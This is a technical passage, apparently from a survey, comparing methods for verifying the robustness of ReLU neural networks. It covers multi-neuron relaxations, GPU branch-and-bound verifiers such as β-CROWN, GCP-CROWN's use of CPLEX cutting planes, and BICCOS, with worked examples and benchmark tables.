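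2. Pass this input forwards through the same linear relaxations to get a value for every neuron.
3. At each neuron, look for the most violated inequality and, if there is one, use it in place of the top side of the triangle.
4. Run the backward pass again and keep the better of the two bounds.

Each neuron has only one upper limit at a time, so the new bound can be looser than the triangle LP's. FastC2V still proved more images robust than the LP on six of seven networks, in much less time. The slower method, OptC2V, adds the inequalities to the LP as cuts, in three rounds for each bound. It proved more images robust than the plain LP on all seven networks and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long.

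### Several neurons at once

Another way past the barrier is to relax several neurons of a layer together. In the example, the two triangles allow $y_s$ and $y_d$ to add up to 3. But $s + d = 2x_1 \le 2$, so if both neurons are on, their outputs add up to at most 2. If only one is on, its output is also at most 2. The constraint $y_s + y_d \le 2$ therefore holds in every case and settles the property by itself.

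kPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, derives such constraints for groups of k neurons by computing the convex hull over their on and off states. A group can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, so k must stay small. An LP solver then bounds the network with the added constraints.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation this requires by approximating the convex hulls. It also handles activation functions other than ReLU. Compared with earlier tools, it verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a realistic network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

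For each of four networks, the table shows the share of the first 1,000 test images that each method proved robust and its average time per image. The first four rows come from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and Wang and colleagues compiled the rest. The times come from different machines. DeepPoly is a backward pass equivalent to CROWN's.

| Method | MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
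|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 16.0%, 0.7 s | 25.9%, 5.6 s | 16.2%, 0.9 s | 35.9%, 2.8 s |
| Triangle LP | 20.1%, 51 s | 30.7%, 2,825 s | 24.2%, 23 s | 37.3%, 38 s |
| FastC2V | 27.9%, 8.7 s | 39.2%, 57 s | 27.4%, 5.3 s | 39.0%, 15 s |
| OptC2V | 42.9%, 137 s | 52.8%, 3,451 s | 43.6%, 55 s | 39.8%, 105 s |
| kPoly | 44.1%, 307 s | 50.6%, 464 s | 34.7%, 477 s | 39.9%, 86 s |
| PRIMA | 51.0%, 159 s | 62.4%, 395 s | 59.8%, 42 s | 44.6%, 13 s |
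| β-CROWN with branching | 69.9%, 102 s | 73.5%, 95 s | 72.7%, 7.0 s | 46.3%, 6.8 s |
| Not disproved by attacks | 84.2% | 91.1% | 73.2% | 48.1% |

On the first MNIST network, OptC2V and kPoly proved more than twice as many images robust as the triangle LP, and PRIMA improved on both. The barrier was therefore real, and both routes got past it. But β-CROWN did better on every network and took less time than PRIMA. It uses only the triangle relaxation for each neuron and gets past the barrier by branching. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it resolved nearly every image that attacks had not already shown to be non-robust.

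### Active sets: the inequalities on a GPU

The comparison with β-CROWN is between tighter relaxations without branching and a looser one with branching. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) combined tighter relaxations with branching in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, using Anderson and colleagues' inequalities in a complete verifier on a GPU.

De Palma and colleagues first had to fix the formulation. Its constants come from the ranges of a neuron's inputs, so the bounds they imply are no tighter than those from interval arithmetic. If a verifier already has better pre-activation bounds, the original formulation does not use them and can be looser than the triangle relaxation. In their small example, interval arithmetic gives one neuron an upper bound of 3, whereas an LP gives 2.25. They therefore keep the two big-M inequalities with the best available bounds l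 and u, and add the rest of the family.

As the previous section explained, any nonnegative multipliers for the constraints of an LP give a valid bound. An exponential number of inequalities needs an exponential number of multipliers, but all except a few can stay at zero. The solver keeps track of those few, the active set:

1. Find good multipliers for the big-M relaxation by gradient ascent.
2. Take the point at which the current bound is attained and find each neuron's most violated inequality there.
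3. Add multipliers for these inequalities to the active set.
4. Continue the gradient ascent, and add more inequalities after a fixed number of steps.

The quality of the bounds depends heavily on which inequalities the solver uses. When De Palma and colleagues added inequalities at random, the bounds were only marginally better than those of the triangle relaxation. When they added the most violated ones, their solver obtained better bounds than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Even on a CPU, their solver was faster than Gurobi and gave better bounds, so the GPU was not the only reason for its advantage.

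However, the inequalities do not suit a GPU as well as triangles do. Each one uses its own subset of the neuron's inputs. A convolutional layer normally applies the same small filter across the whole image, but with these inequalities, different weights drop out at every position. Standard convolution routines cannot do this, so De Palma and colleagues wrote their own. Time and memory per step also grow with the active set, which leaves less room for batching subproblems. Their second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this memory growth but was usually slower to reach good bounds.

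They tested the bounds on the OVAL benchmark with a one-hour time limit. The first three methods in the table used the BaBSR branching rule, and the fourth used Gurobi's own search. The table lists the mean time, the mean number of subproblems and the share of timeouts.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M relaxation, GPU | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
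| Active sets, GPU | 422 s; 9,472; 7% | 170 s; 1,873; 3% | 227 s; 2,302; 2% |
| Gurobi's LPs, up to one cut per neuron | 949 s; 1,572; 15% | 762 s; 514; 6% | 800 s; 392; 2% |
| Full MILP in Gurobi with the cuts | 3,228 s; 226; 82% | 2,501 s; 101; 64% | 3,339 s; 435; 91% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the inequalities, because the hardware, branching rule and type of solver are the same. On Base, the search with the inequalities needed about a seventh as many subproblems and half the time. More tightening helped only up to a point. In a version that used active sets only for hard subproblems, raising the number of steps from 100 to 600 cut the mean time on Base from 415 to 360 seconds, but 1,650 steps increased it to 463.

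The inequalities that had made a small network seven times faster to solve now seem to have slowed Gurobi down. With them, Gurobi timed out on 64% to 91% of the properties, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 57% for the plain big-M MILP in the rerun described in the section on branching, which used the same type of processor. Other settings may have differed between the two experiments, but Gurobi processed only a few hundred subproblems per property with the inequalities, so it probably spent most of the hour solving the enlarged LPs.

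### Why fewer branches still lost

Wang and colleagues report slightly different figures for active sets on Base, probably from an earlier version of the work: 382 seconds, about 12,000 branches and 7% timeouts. With the same branching rule, β-CROWN took 226 seconds despite exploring more than 500,000 branches.

By these averages, active sets processed about 31 branches per second and β-CROWN about 2,250. β-CROWN needed 42 times as many branches but processed them 72 times as fast, so it was 1.7 times faster overall. Its newer GPU could account for all of this small lead. β-CROWN's best version had a clearer lead because it used the FSB branching rule, which active sets could also have used.

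On Deep, active sets averaged about 2,500 branches despite their stronger relaxation, while β-CROWN averaged only 205. A few properties that ran until the time limit may have raised the average for active sets. β-CROWN also optimizes its pre-activation bounds, and a triangle relaxation with tight bounds l and u can be tighter than a stronger encoding with loose ones.

In the 2020 competition, ERAN, a toolbox from the group that developed kPoly, ran on the same benchmark using 14 CPU cores. It timed out on 5% of the properties on Base and none on Deep, compared with 7% and 2% for active sets. But its mean time was 806 seconds on Base and 546 on Deep, and De Palma and colleagues' verifier was faster on most properties.

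### MN-BaB and the verifiers of today

MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, adds PRIMA's constraints to a branch-and-bound search. Like the active-set solver, it optimizes the multipliers on a GPU, so it does not need an LP solver for every subproblem.

The constraints brought no clear advantage over β-CROWN in tests by Zhang and colleagues. On four CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB took roughly 3 to 12 times as long as β-CROWN, and it proved a smaller share of images robust on three of them and the same share on the fourth. On the 2021 edition of the OVAL benchmark, MN-BaB proved 10 of 30 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 11. Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival method and may not have found MN-BaB's best settings. In the 2022 competition, MN-BaB came second on a new sample of this benchmark, proving 19 of 30 properties. α,β-CROWN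 proved 25, but by then it was using cuts from a MILP solver.

Recent papers suggest that relaxations of this kind now play little part in the leading verifiers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the state of the art as the triangle relaxation with adjustable slopes, combined with branch and bound, and says that scalability depends on which neurons are split. This evidence is indirect, because a general description can omit options that some tools still offer. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (May 2026) does mention tools that compute multi-neuron bounds for all neurons, but describes their running time as a significant drawback. It proposes computing such bounds for only a few selected neurons, as an alternative to branching on them.

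Zhang and colleagues argue that these relaxations had limited success partly because many of them need an LP solver, which rules out fast bound propagation on a GPU. That explains why kPoly and OptC2V are slow, but not why active sets and MN-BaB, which both run on GPUs, failed to displace β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the constraints cover only a few neurons in one layer or two neighbouring layers. Cuts from a MILP solver can link neurons across the whole network, and they helped far more, as the next section shows.

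Competition from branching is probably the main reason. Fixing a neuron removes its relaxation error, and a GPU can process the resulting subproblems in large batches. A stronger encoding only reduces the error, and it slows down every bound computation in the tree, including those for easy subproblems where the triangle relaxation would have been enough. De Palma and colleagues' comparison shows that the inequalities are worth the extra computation when everything else is equal. But verifier developers could shrink the tree with less computation by improving slopes, pre-activation bounds and branching rules, and these improvements kept the triangle relaxation competitive.

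## GCP-CROWN: cuts from CPLEX inside a GPU verifier

By 2021, GPU verifiers were much faster than MILP solvers on average, but MILP solvers settled some instances on which the best verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. A solver that never branches must have raised the bound above zero at the root, and cuts are one of the main ways it can do that. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published GCP-CROWN, which uses cuts from a MILP solver in a GPU verifier.

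Lu and Kumar's results had already suggested that different properties are hard for the two kinds of tool. They sorted 1,666 properties of the Base network into easy, medium and hard by how long BaBSR took. BaBSR's mean time was 545 seconds on the easy properties, 1,370 on the medium and 3,128 on the hard. MIPplanet, which hands the whole MILP to Gurobi, averaged 1,499, 2,241 and 2,251 seconds. It took about as long on the hard properties as on the medium ones. On the hard ones it was faster on average than BaBSR, although it timed out slightly more often. Sorting by BaBSR's times exaggerates the contrast, because it puts BaBSR's slowest runs in the hard group.

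### Rounding and Gomory cuts

Solvers derive many of their cuts from the fact that an integer variable cannot take a value between two whole numbers. A variant of the two-neuron network shows how this works. Give each neuron a constant of −1.5, and let

$$f(x) = 0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1.5).$$

Both neurons have pre-activation bounds of −3.5 and 0.5. Their inputs add up to $2x_1 - 3$, which is always negative, so the two neurons are never both on. Each outputs at most 0.5, so the true minimum of f is 0.1. The LP relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, reached for example at the input (1, 0), where both relaxed outputs are 0.375 and both binary variables are ¾.

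In the big-M encoding, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ a − l(1 − z) together imply a ≥ l(1 − z). For the two neurons, this means

$$3.5\,z_s \le x_1 + x_2 + 2, \qquad 3.5\,z_d \le x_1 - x_2 + 2.$$

Adding the two gives $3.5(z_s + z_d) \le 2x_1 + 4 \le 6$, so $z_s + z_d$ is at most 12/7, or about 1.71. But the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number, so the solver can round the limit down:

$$z_s + z_d \le 1.$$

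This cut excludes the relaxed solution, where the sum is 1.5. Since each output is at most 0.5 times its binary variable, the two outputs now add up to at most 0.5, and the LP bound rises to the true minimum of 0.1.

Mixed-integer rounding extends the idea to constraints that also contain continuous variables. Suppose z is an integer, t is continuous and nonnegative, and z ≤ b + t. If r is the fractional part of b, then

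$$z \le \lfloor b \rfloor + \frac{t}{1 - r}$$

is a valid cut. For b = 1.71, z can reach 2 only if t is at least 0.29. The cut agrees with the original constraint at that point and is stricter for smaller t.

Gomory's mixed-integer cuts apply similar reasoning to the equations that simplex has at hand when it finishes. In the original two-neuron network, the root solution was $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, $y_s = 1$ and $z_s = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Four constraints on these variables hold with equality there. For any other point, let $p_1$ to $p_4$ measure the distance from equality:

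$$p_1 = 2z_s - y_s, \quad p_2 = s + 2(1 - z_s) - y_s, \quad p_3 = 1 - x_1, \quad p_4 = 1 + x_2.$$

All four are nonnegative, and simplex has expressed $z_s$ in terms of them:

$$z_s = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(p_1 + p_4 - p_2 - p_3).$$

$p_1 + p_4$ must be at least 2 when $z_s = 1$, and $p_2 + p_3$ must be at least 2 when $z_s = 0$. The four distances therefore add up to at least 2 in both cases, and writing out that sum gives $y_s \le 1 + x_2$. Anderson and colleagues' family produced the same inequality for this neuron in the previous section. A general-purpose solver can derive it without any information that the constraints describe a ReLU.

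### A multiplier for every cut

Earlier bound propagation methods could not use the cut $z_s + z_d \le 1$ because they work with the triangle relaxation, which eliminates z. They also accepted only constraints of particular forms, such as a split on one neuron, while a solver's cuts can combine variables from several layers.

GCP-CROWN accepts any linear constraint on the network's variables. With $a_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ for the inputs, outputs and binary variables of the neurons in layer i, a general cut is

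$$\sum_i \left( h_i^\top a_i + g_i^\top y_i + q_i^\top z_i \right) \le d.$$

The cut can also include the network's inputs. As with any LP constraint, multiplying the cut by some λ ≥ 0 and adding the result to the objective keeps the lower bound valid. When the backward pass reaches layer i, it adds $\lambda g_i$ to the coefficients of the neurons' outputs and $\lambda h_i$ to the coefficients of their inputs. A cut that spans five layers adds terms at five stages of the pass.

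The binary variables need a new rule. Suppose that the pass reaches an unstable neuron whose output has the coefficient −C, with C ≥ 0, and whose binary variable has the coefficient w from the cuts. The task is to bound −Cy + wz from below by a linear function of a. The two upper limits on y in the big-M encoding are y ≤ a − l(1 − z) and y ≤ uz. Using the first with weight π and the second with weight C − π gives

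$$-Cy + wz \;\ge\; -\pi a + \pi l + \big(w - \pi l - (C - \pi)u\big)\,z.$$

GCP-CROWN chooses π so that the last bracket is zero and z disappears:

$$\pi = \frac{uC - w}{u - l}.$$

If this value lies below 0 or above C, the program uses 0 or C instead and sets z to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. With w = 0, the result is C times the top side of the triangle, as in CROWN. A nonzero w changes the slope of that line, so the cut affects the bound even though z no longer appears in it. If the output has a positive coefficient, the neuron keeps its adjustable line αa, and the program again sets z to the end of its range that gives the lower value.

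In the variant network, both outputs have the coefficient −1, so C = 1, and the cut gives w = λ for both neurons. The backward pass then yields

$$f(x) \;\ge\; 0.6 - \lambda - \frac{0.5 - \lambda}{4}\,(2x_1 + 4)$$

for λ up to 0.5. The minimum over the box is at $x_1 = 1$ and equals −0.15 + 0.5λ. Without the cut, at λ = 0, this is the LP bound of −0.15. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.1, which proves the property without branching. Beyond that the bound falls again, so gradient ascent would settle at 0.5.

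β-CROWN is a special case. Its condition for a neuron fixed as on, a ≥ 0, is the cut −a ≤ 0, which involves one neuron and no binary variable. Multiplying it by λ adds −λa, which is β-CROWN's own term for the split. GCP-CROWN therefore needs only one kind of multiplier for splits and cuts, and it optimizes these multipliers together with the slopes.

Unlike β-CROWN's bound, GCP-CROWN's may remain below the LP optimum even with the best slopes and multipliers. The formula for π gives the best constant for each neuron but ignores the effect on earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues note that a program could optimize π as well, but they use the formula because it keeps the backward pass simple. The bound is valid either way.

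### CPLEX on the CPU, the search on the GPU

Zhang and colleagues took the cuts from CPLEX. They say Gurobi is usually faster on verification problems but cannot export its cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching turned off, so it only solves and tightens the MILP's relaxation at the root. Meanwhile, the GPU verifier starts its own branch and bound and adds the cuts when they become available.

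Turning off branching in CPLEX ensures that every cut holds in every subproblem, so all subproblems can share one list of root cuts. Each subproblem is the original problem with some neurons fixed, so a constraint that holds for all solutions of the original also holds there. A cut that CPLEX derived after fixing a neuron might be valid only in that branch.

When De Palma and colleagues added strong inequalities to Gurobi, it had to solve a larger LP in each subproblem. GCP-CROWN also avoids this problem, because CPLEX solves large LPs only at the root. The GPU then applies the resulting cuts to thousands of subproblems with a few extra matrix products.

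*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original propagation rule could give incorrect results when subproblems shared cuts, because it made no provision for binary variables that a split had already fixed. For example, in a branch where the first neuron is on, $z_1$ is 1, so the cut $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1$ allows either state for the second neuron. If a program dropped $z_1$ from the cut along with the neuron's relaxation, the cut would become $z_2 \ge 1$, which wrongly forces the second neuron on. Zhou and colleagues extended the rule so that $z_1$ contributes its fixed value. The cuts stay unchanged, so the subproblems can still share them.

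### Gurobi with better starting bounds

Zhang and colleagues' baseline α-CROWN+MIP helps show whether Gurobi did badly in earlier comparisons because of its search or because of the bounds it was given. α-CROWN first computes tight pre-activation bounds on the GPU, then Gurobi solves the whole MILP with these bounds on 16 CPU cores. The baseline uses no custom branching rule and no bound propagation during the search.

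The table compares GCP-CROWN with other methods on OVAL Base and on two benchmarks from the 2021 verification competition, oval21 (720-second time limit) and cifar10-resnet (300 seconds). Each of the 30 instances in oval21 is solved only if the verifier rules out all nine wrong labels. The GPU search without cuts is β-CROWN on OVAL Base and α,β-CROWN on the other two benchmarks.

| Method | OVAL Base, mean time and timeouts | oval21, instances proved | cifar10-resnet, instances proved |
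|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s; 68% | – | – |
| α-CROWN+MIP | 336 s; 3% | 15 | 46 |
| GPU search without cuts | 118 s; 3% | 11 | 58 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 s; 0% | 23 | 63 |

MIPplanet and α-CROWN+MIP both leave the search to Gurobi, but on OVAL Base MIPplanet timed out on 68 properties and α-CROWN+MIP on three. α-CROWN+MIP solved as many properties as β-CROWN, though it took about 235 seconds per solved property compared with β-CROWN's 11, if each timeout counts as a full hour. Its result still contradicts the idea that Gurobi's search is simply unsuited to networks of this size.

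Better bounds are probably the main reason for the improvement, though the comparison does not isolate their effect. MIPplanet's figures come from older experiments, so the machine and probably the version of Gurobi changed too. However, MIPplanet still timed out on 57% of the properties when De Palma and colleagues reran it. The choice of properties also matters. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) used a larger selection from Lu and Kumar's collection, on which MIPplanet timed out on 36% of properties for Base, 80% for Wide and 74% for Deep. On the OVAL selection, Base was the hardest network for MIPplanet.

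In the MIPVerify ablations, looser bounds alone made Gurobi far slower, which makes the explanation more plausible. The bounds affect every cut that Gurobi derives from the big-M constraints, as well as the LP at every node.

Comparing β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on OVAL Base shows what cuts add to a GPU search. β-CROWN's average time comes mostly from three timeouts of an hour each. GCP-CROWN averaged four seconds, or about 400 seconds for all 100 properties, so it must have proved those three properties in less than seven minutes altogether. The improvement is therefore concentrated in a few hard cases, as one would expect if cuts were the reason that only MILP solvers had been able to settle some instances.

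### Where the order reverses

oval21 uses the same three networks as the original OVAL benchmark, and tools with a MILP solver did well on it. α-CROWN+MIP proved 15 instances and α,β-CROWN only 11. Venus2, another verifier built around a MILP solver, proved 17 with the help of its own cuts, which the next section covers. GCP-CROWN proved 23, more than twice as many as the GPU verifier without cuts.

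On cifar10-resnet, whose residual networks are deeper, α-CROWN+MIP fell behind, proving 46 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 58 and GCP-CROWN proved 63. α-CROWN again supplied the starting bounds, so loose bounds are unlikely to be the reason. Larger LPs at each node probably contributed, as did the shorter time limit, which gave Gurobi less than half as long per instance as on oval21.

GCP-CROWN was the best method in both cases, although neither of the approaches it combines was consistently better than the other. On oval21 it solved eight more instances than α-CROWN+MIP, even though Gurobi generates its own cuts and is ordinarily the faster solver. This is probably because the GPU can apply the cuts to far more subproblems in the same time.

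### What the cuts contain

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts for the oval21 benchmark. Its 30 instances have nine wrong labels each, which gives 270 properties. α-CROWN alone proved most of the easy ones, and 39 hard properties remained. CPLEX produced 65,647 cuts for these, ranging from 318 to 4,162 per property and averaging 1,683.

| Variables in the cut | Number of cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|
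| at least one binary variable | 65,647 | 100% |
| variables from more than one layer | 65,301 | 99.5% |
| at least one network input | 65,197 | 99.3% |
| at least one neuron output | 51,617 | 79% |
| at least one neuron input | 23,600 | 36% |

Every cut contains a binary variable, so earlier bound propagation methods could not have used any cut in its original form. Almost all cuts also combine variables from different layers. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the constraints earlier work often used, which stay within a single ReLU layer, are not the best choice in general.

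The count does not measure how much of the network each cut covers. A cut can involve more than one layer and still concern only one neuron. For example, the inequality $y_s \le 1 + x_2$ from the two-neuron network links an input with a neuron in the first hidden layer. The analysis also gives totals for all cuts together, so it is unclear whether a few cuts provide most of the benefit.

Before any branching, the average α-CROWN bound on the 39 properties was −2.54. The cuts raised the bound by 0.04 to 1.54, with an average of 0.51. They were enough to prove four properties without any splits. For a typical hard property, the cuts closed only about a fifth of the gap to zero, and branching had to close the rest.

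Such a modest improvement can still make the search much smaller, because the cuts apply throughout the tree. If the bound in many branches rises above zero one level earlier, the verifier doesn't have to split those branches again. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on the OVAL networks, the average number of subproblems for properties that needed branching fell from about 36,300 with β-CROWN to 13,200 with GCP-CROWN. The two averages cover different sets of properties, because GCP-CROWN also proved some that β-CROWN could not, presumably among the harder ones.

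### Larger networks and the start-up time

Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on one machine, with an Nvidia H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores, and used the FSB branching rule for both. The table gives the share of problems each method proved and its mean time. The last column gives the average number of cuts for properties that needed branching. CNN-A and CNN-B are convolutional architectures, and CNN-B is larger. "Adv" marks adversarial training.

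| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 66.7%, 23 s | 83.3%, 32 s | 5,635 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5%, 4.8 s | 47.5%, 9.7 s | 437 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 353 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s | 49.0%, 10.1 s | 274 |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3.5 s | 70.5%, 7.3 s | 493 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 15 s | 59.5%, 19 s | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5%, 29 s | 67.0%, 32 s | 0 |

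The improvement on OVAL is by far the largest. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, GCP-CROWN proved an additional 3% of the problems for CNN-A and 1.5% for CNN-B. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) gives a similar figure of 2% for CNN-B, taken from published results because its authors had no access to CPLEX and so could not run GCP-CROWN. Finding many cuts does not guarantee better results. On the MNIST network, CPLEX found almost 500 cuts per property, but GCP-CROWN proved slightly fewer problems than β-CROWN and took twice as long.

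On the image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, GCP-CROWN had no cuts to apply. The networks have between 5.4 million and more than 30 million parameters, and CPLEX could not solve even the first LP relaxation, which it needs to derive cuts, within 200 seconds. GCP-CROWN therefore did the same work as β-CROWN, and running CPLEX alongside it added nothing. The size of the LP had also held back BaBSR on larger networks.

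Even when CPLEX runs in parallel, calling it and retrieving its results takes a few seconds. This probably accounts for most of the three to four seconds that GCP-CROWN added to the mean time on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The delay matters little for a property that would otherwise run for an hour, but a GPU verifier finishes many properties in only a few seconds. The longer mean times on the smaller networks are harder to interpret because they also include hard properties that only GCP-CROWN proved.

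α,β-CROWN's developers have kept both ways of using a MILP solver. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tool uses GCP-CROWN's cutting-plane method together with BICCOS, which derives cuts from the verifier's own search. For smaller networks, it also uses α-CROWN+MIP and so leaves the search to the MILP solver.

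## Cuts and tighter bounds derived from the search itself

CPLEX produced no cuts for GCP-CROWN on the largest networks because it could not solve even the first LP in time. A verifier can instead derive constraints from its own computations, without solving an LP for the whole network. Some of these constraints forbid combinations of neuron states, and others narrow the range of inputs a subproblem has to cover.

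### Venus: dependencies between neurons

Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) presented the verifier Venus in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*. Venus looks for pairs of unstable neurons in which fixing one in a particular state determines the state of the other. With n unstable neurons, each such dependency rules out a quarter of the 2ⁿ combinations of states.

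The variant network from the previous section has a dependency of this kind. Its two neurons have the inputs s = $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and d = $x_1 - x_2 - 1.5$. For neurons in the same layer, Venus sets each input to zero in turn and computes the range of the other. If d = 0, then $x_2 = x_1 - 1.5$ and s = $2x_1 - 3$, which is at most −1. By the same calculation, d is at most −1 if s = 0. The possible pairs (s, d) form a convex set. If one pair had two positive values, a straight line from it to a pair with s = 0 would cross d = 0 at a positive s, which the first calculation excludes. If s is on, d must therefore be off:

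$$z_s + z_d \le 1.$$

In the previous section, a MILP solver obtained the same cut by rounding.

Between layers, Venus checks whether switching a neuron off, which makes its contribution to the next layer zero, would fix the sign of a neuron's input in that layer. Switching the first neuron on restricts that input much less, because the first neuron's output could still be anything from 0 to u.

Few dependencies exist while most neurons are still unstable, so Venus searches for them during the MILP solver's branch and bound, using bounds that reflect the neurons fixed so far. A dependency found this way may hold only in that branch. GCP-CROWN avoids this problem by turning off branching in CPLEX, whereas Venus adds a term to the cut for every fixed neuron. If the dependency between s and d holds only while a neuron k is on, the cut becomes

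$$z_s + z_d \le 1 + (1 - z_k),$$

which has no effect when k is off. As *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes, Venus passes the cuts to the solver through callbacks, functions that the solver runs during its search.

Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus is at least ten times faster than competing tools. Venus also splits the input box and uses tighter pre-activation bounds, so the speed-up can't be attributed to the cuts alone. Zhou and colleagues later tested a newer version, Venus2, with a limit of 200 seconds per problem. It proved 47.5% of the problems on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, compared with 45.5% for β-CROWN, but only 35.5% on the MNIST network, compared with 71% for β-CROWN.

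The analysis resembles probing, in which a MILP solver tentatively fixes a binary variable at 0 and then at 1 and records what each choice implies. Botoeva and colleagues present their version as new, although they add cuts through the solver's standard mechanism.

### BICCOS: cuts from discarded subproblems

When β-CROWN raises a subproblem's bound above zero, it discards the subproblem and makes no further use of it. BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, turns it into a cut. The bound proves that no counterexample has that combination of neuron states. If P is the set of neurons fixed as on and N the set fixed as off, the cut is

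$$\sum_{i \in P} z_i - \sum_{i \in N} z_i \le |P| - 1.$$

Only the discarded combination violates the cut. Unlike a cut from CPLEX, it may exclude inputs that the network can receive, but f is positive on all of them, so it cannot exclude a counterexample.

For an example with three neurons, add a third input $x_3$ in [−1, 1] to the variant network, and a neuron t whose input is $x_3$:

$$f(x) = 0.7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3).$$

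The true minimum is 0.1, and the LP bound at the root is −0.15. Suppose the search splits on t, then s, then d, and finishes the half with t off first. That half has a bound of −0.05, which does not change when s is fixed as on. If d is on as well, the conditions contradict each other, since s + d = $2x_1 - 3$ is always negative. The search discards this subproblem, which yields the cut

$$z_s + z_d - z_t \le 1.$$

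In the other half of the tree, $z_t$ is 1, so the cut only requires $z_s + z_d \le 2$, which is always true. The same happens in any search tree, because two branches separate at some neuron that is on in one and off in the other. A cut from one branch therefore automatically holds in the other.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the combination by removing some of the fixed neurons and recomputing the bound. If the bound is still above zero, the remaining neurons give a stronger cut. In the example, s and d contradict each other whether t is on or off, so BICCOS can remove t and obtain $z_s + z_d \le 1$. In the half with t on, this cut raises the bound from −0.15 to 0.1, so the search can discard that half without splitting it, and the tree shrinks from 11 nodes to seven.

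When choosing which neurons to remove, BICCOS keeps every neuron whose split has a positive multiplier, because that split contributed to the bound. Of the rest, it removes those whose splits raised the bound least. In the experiments, it removed up to half of the neurons in a single round and did this only for the first 40 rounds of branching. It also merges cuts where possible. For instance, $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ and $z_1 - z_2 \le 0$ add up to $2z_1 \le 1$, so $z_1$ must be 0.

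Subproblems near the root have fewer fixed neurons, so they yield shorter cuts. BICCOS explores these subproblems first, whereas β-CROWN tends to go deep into one branch because this uses memory more efficiently.

Before the main search, BICCOS can also run a multi-tree search, which grows several shallow trees that begin with different splits. A cut from one tree can help in another even without shortening, because the other tree may not have split on the same neurons. In the experiments, this phase lasted five rounds, each splitting the 50 most promising subproblems into 400 new ones. BICCOS then keeps the cuts and continues with the tree it has expanded most often.

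### BICCOS and GCP-CROWN compared

The table gives the share of problems proved and the mean time, using the same benchmarks and machine as the comparison of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN in the previous section. The "own cuts" version uses neither multi-tree search nor CPLEX. The automatic version turns on one or both, depending on the problem. The last column gives the share of problems for which no counterexample is known.

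| Benchmark | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, own cuts | BICCOS, automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 83.3%, 32 s | 73.3%, 19 s | 86.7%, 60 s | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 47.5%, 9.7 s | 47.0%, 6.7 s | 48.5%, 10.3 s | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 47.5%, 4.9 s | 49.0%, 4.3 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 49.0%, 10.1 s | 52.0%, 8.2 s | 54.5%, 17.8 s | 65.0% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 70.5%, 7.3 s | 76.5%, 5.6 s | 75.5%, 13.4 s | 76.5% |
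| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 19 s | 62.5%, 12.7 s | 62.5%, 13.6 s | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.0%, 32 s | 70.0%, 13.9 s | 70.0%, 16.3 s | 78.5% |

The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks are too large for CPLEX. BICCOS found about 130 cuts on them for each property that needed branching, and it proved 3% more of the problems than GCP-CROWN on each benchmark.

On OVAL, BICCOS proved 22 of the 30 instances using only its own cuts, while GCP-CROWN, which uses cuts from CPLEX, proved 25. Adding the CPLEX cuts to BICCOS raised its total to 26, so the two kinds of cut complement each other on networks small enough for CPLEX.

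In Zhou and colleagues' results, adding multi-tree search to the basic version raised the share of problems proved on two of ten benchmarks, lowered it on four and made no difference on the other four. They nevertheless say that it significantly improves performance. The search also takes two to ten seconds, which slows down easy problems.

The cuts reduced branching. On CNN-A-Adv for CIFAR-10, the average number of subproblems fell from about 63,800 with β-CROWN to 28,600 with GCP-CROWN, 18,600 with BICCOS's own cuts and 9,900 with the automatic version. Each average covers a different set of problems.

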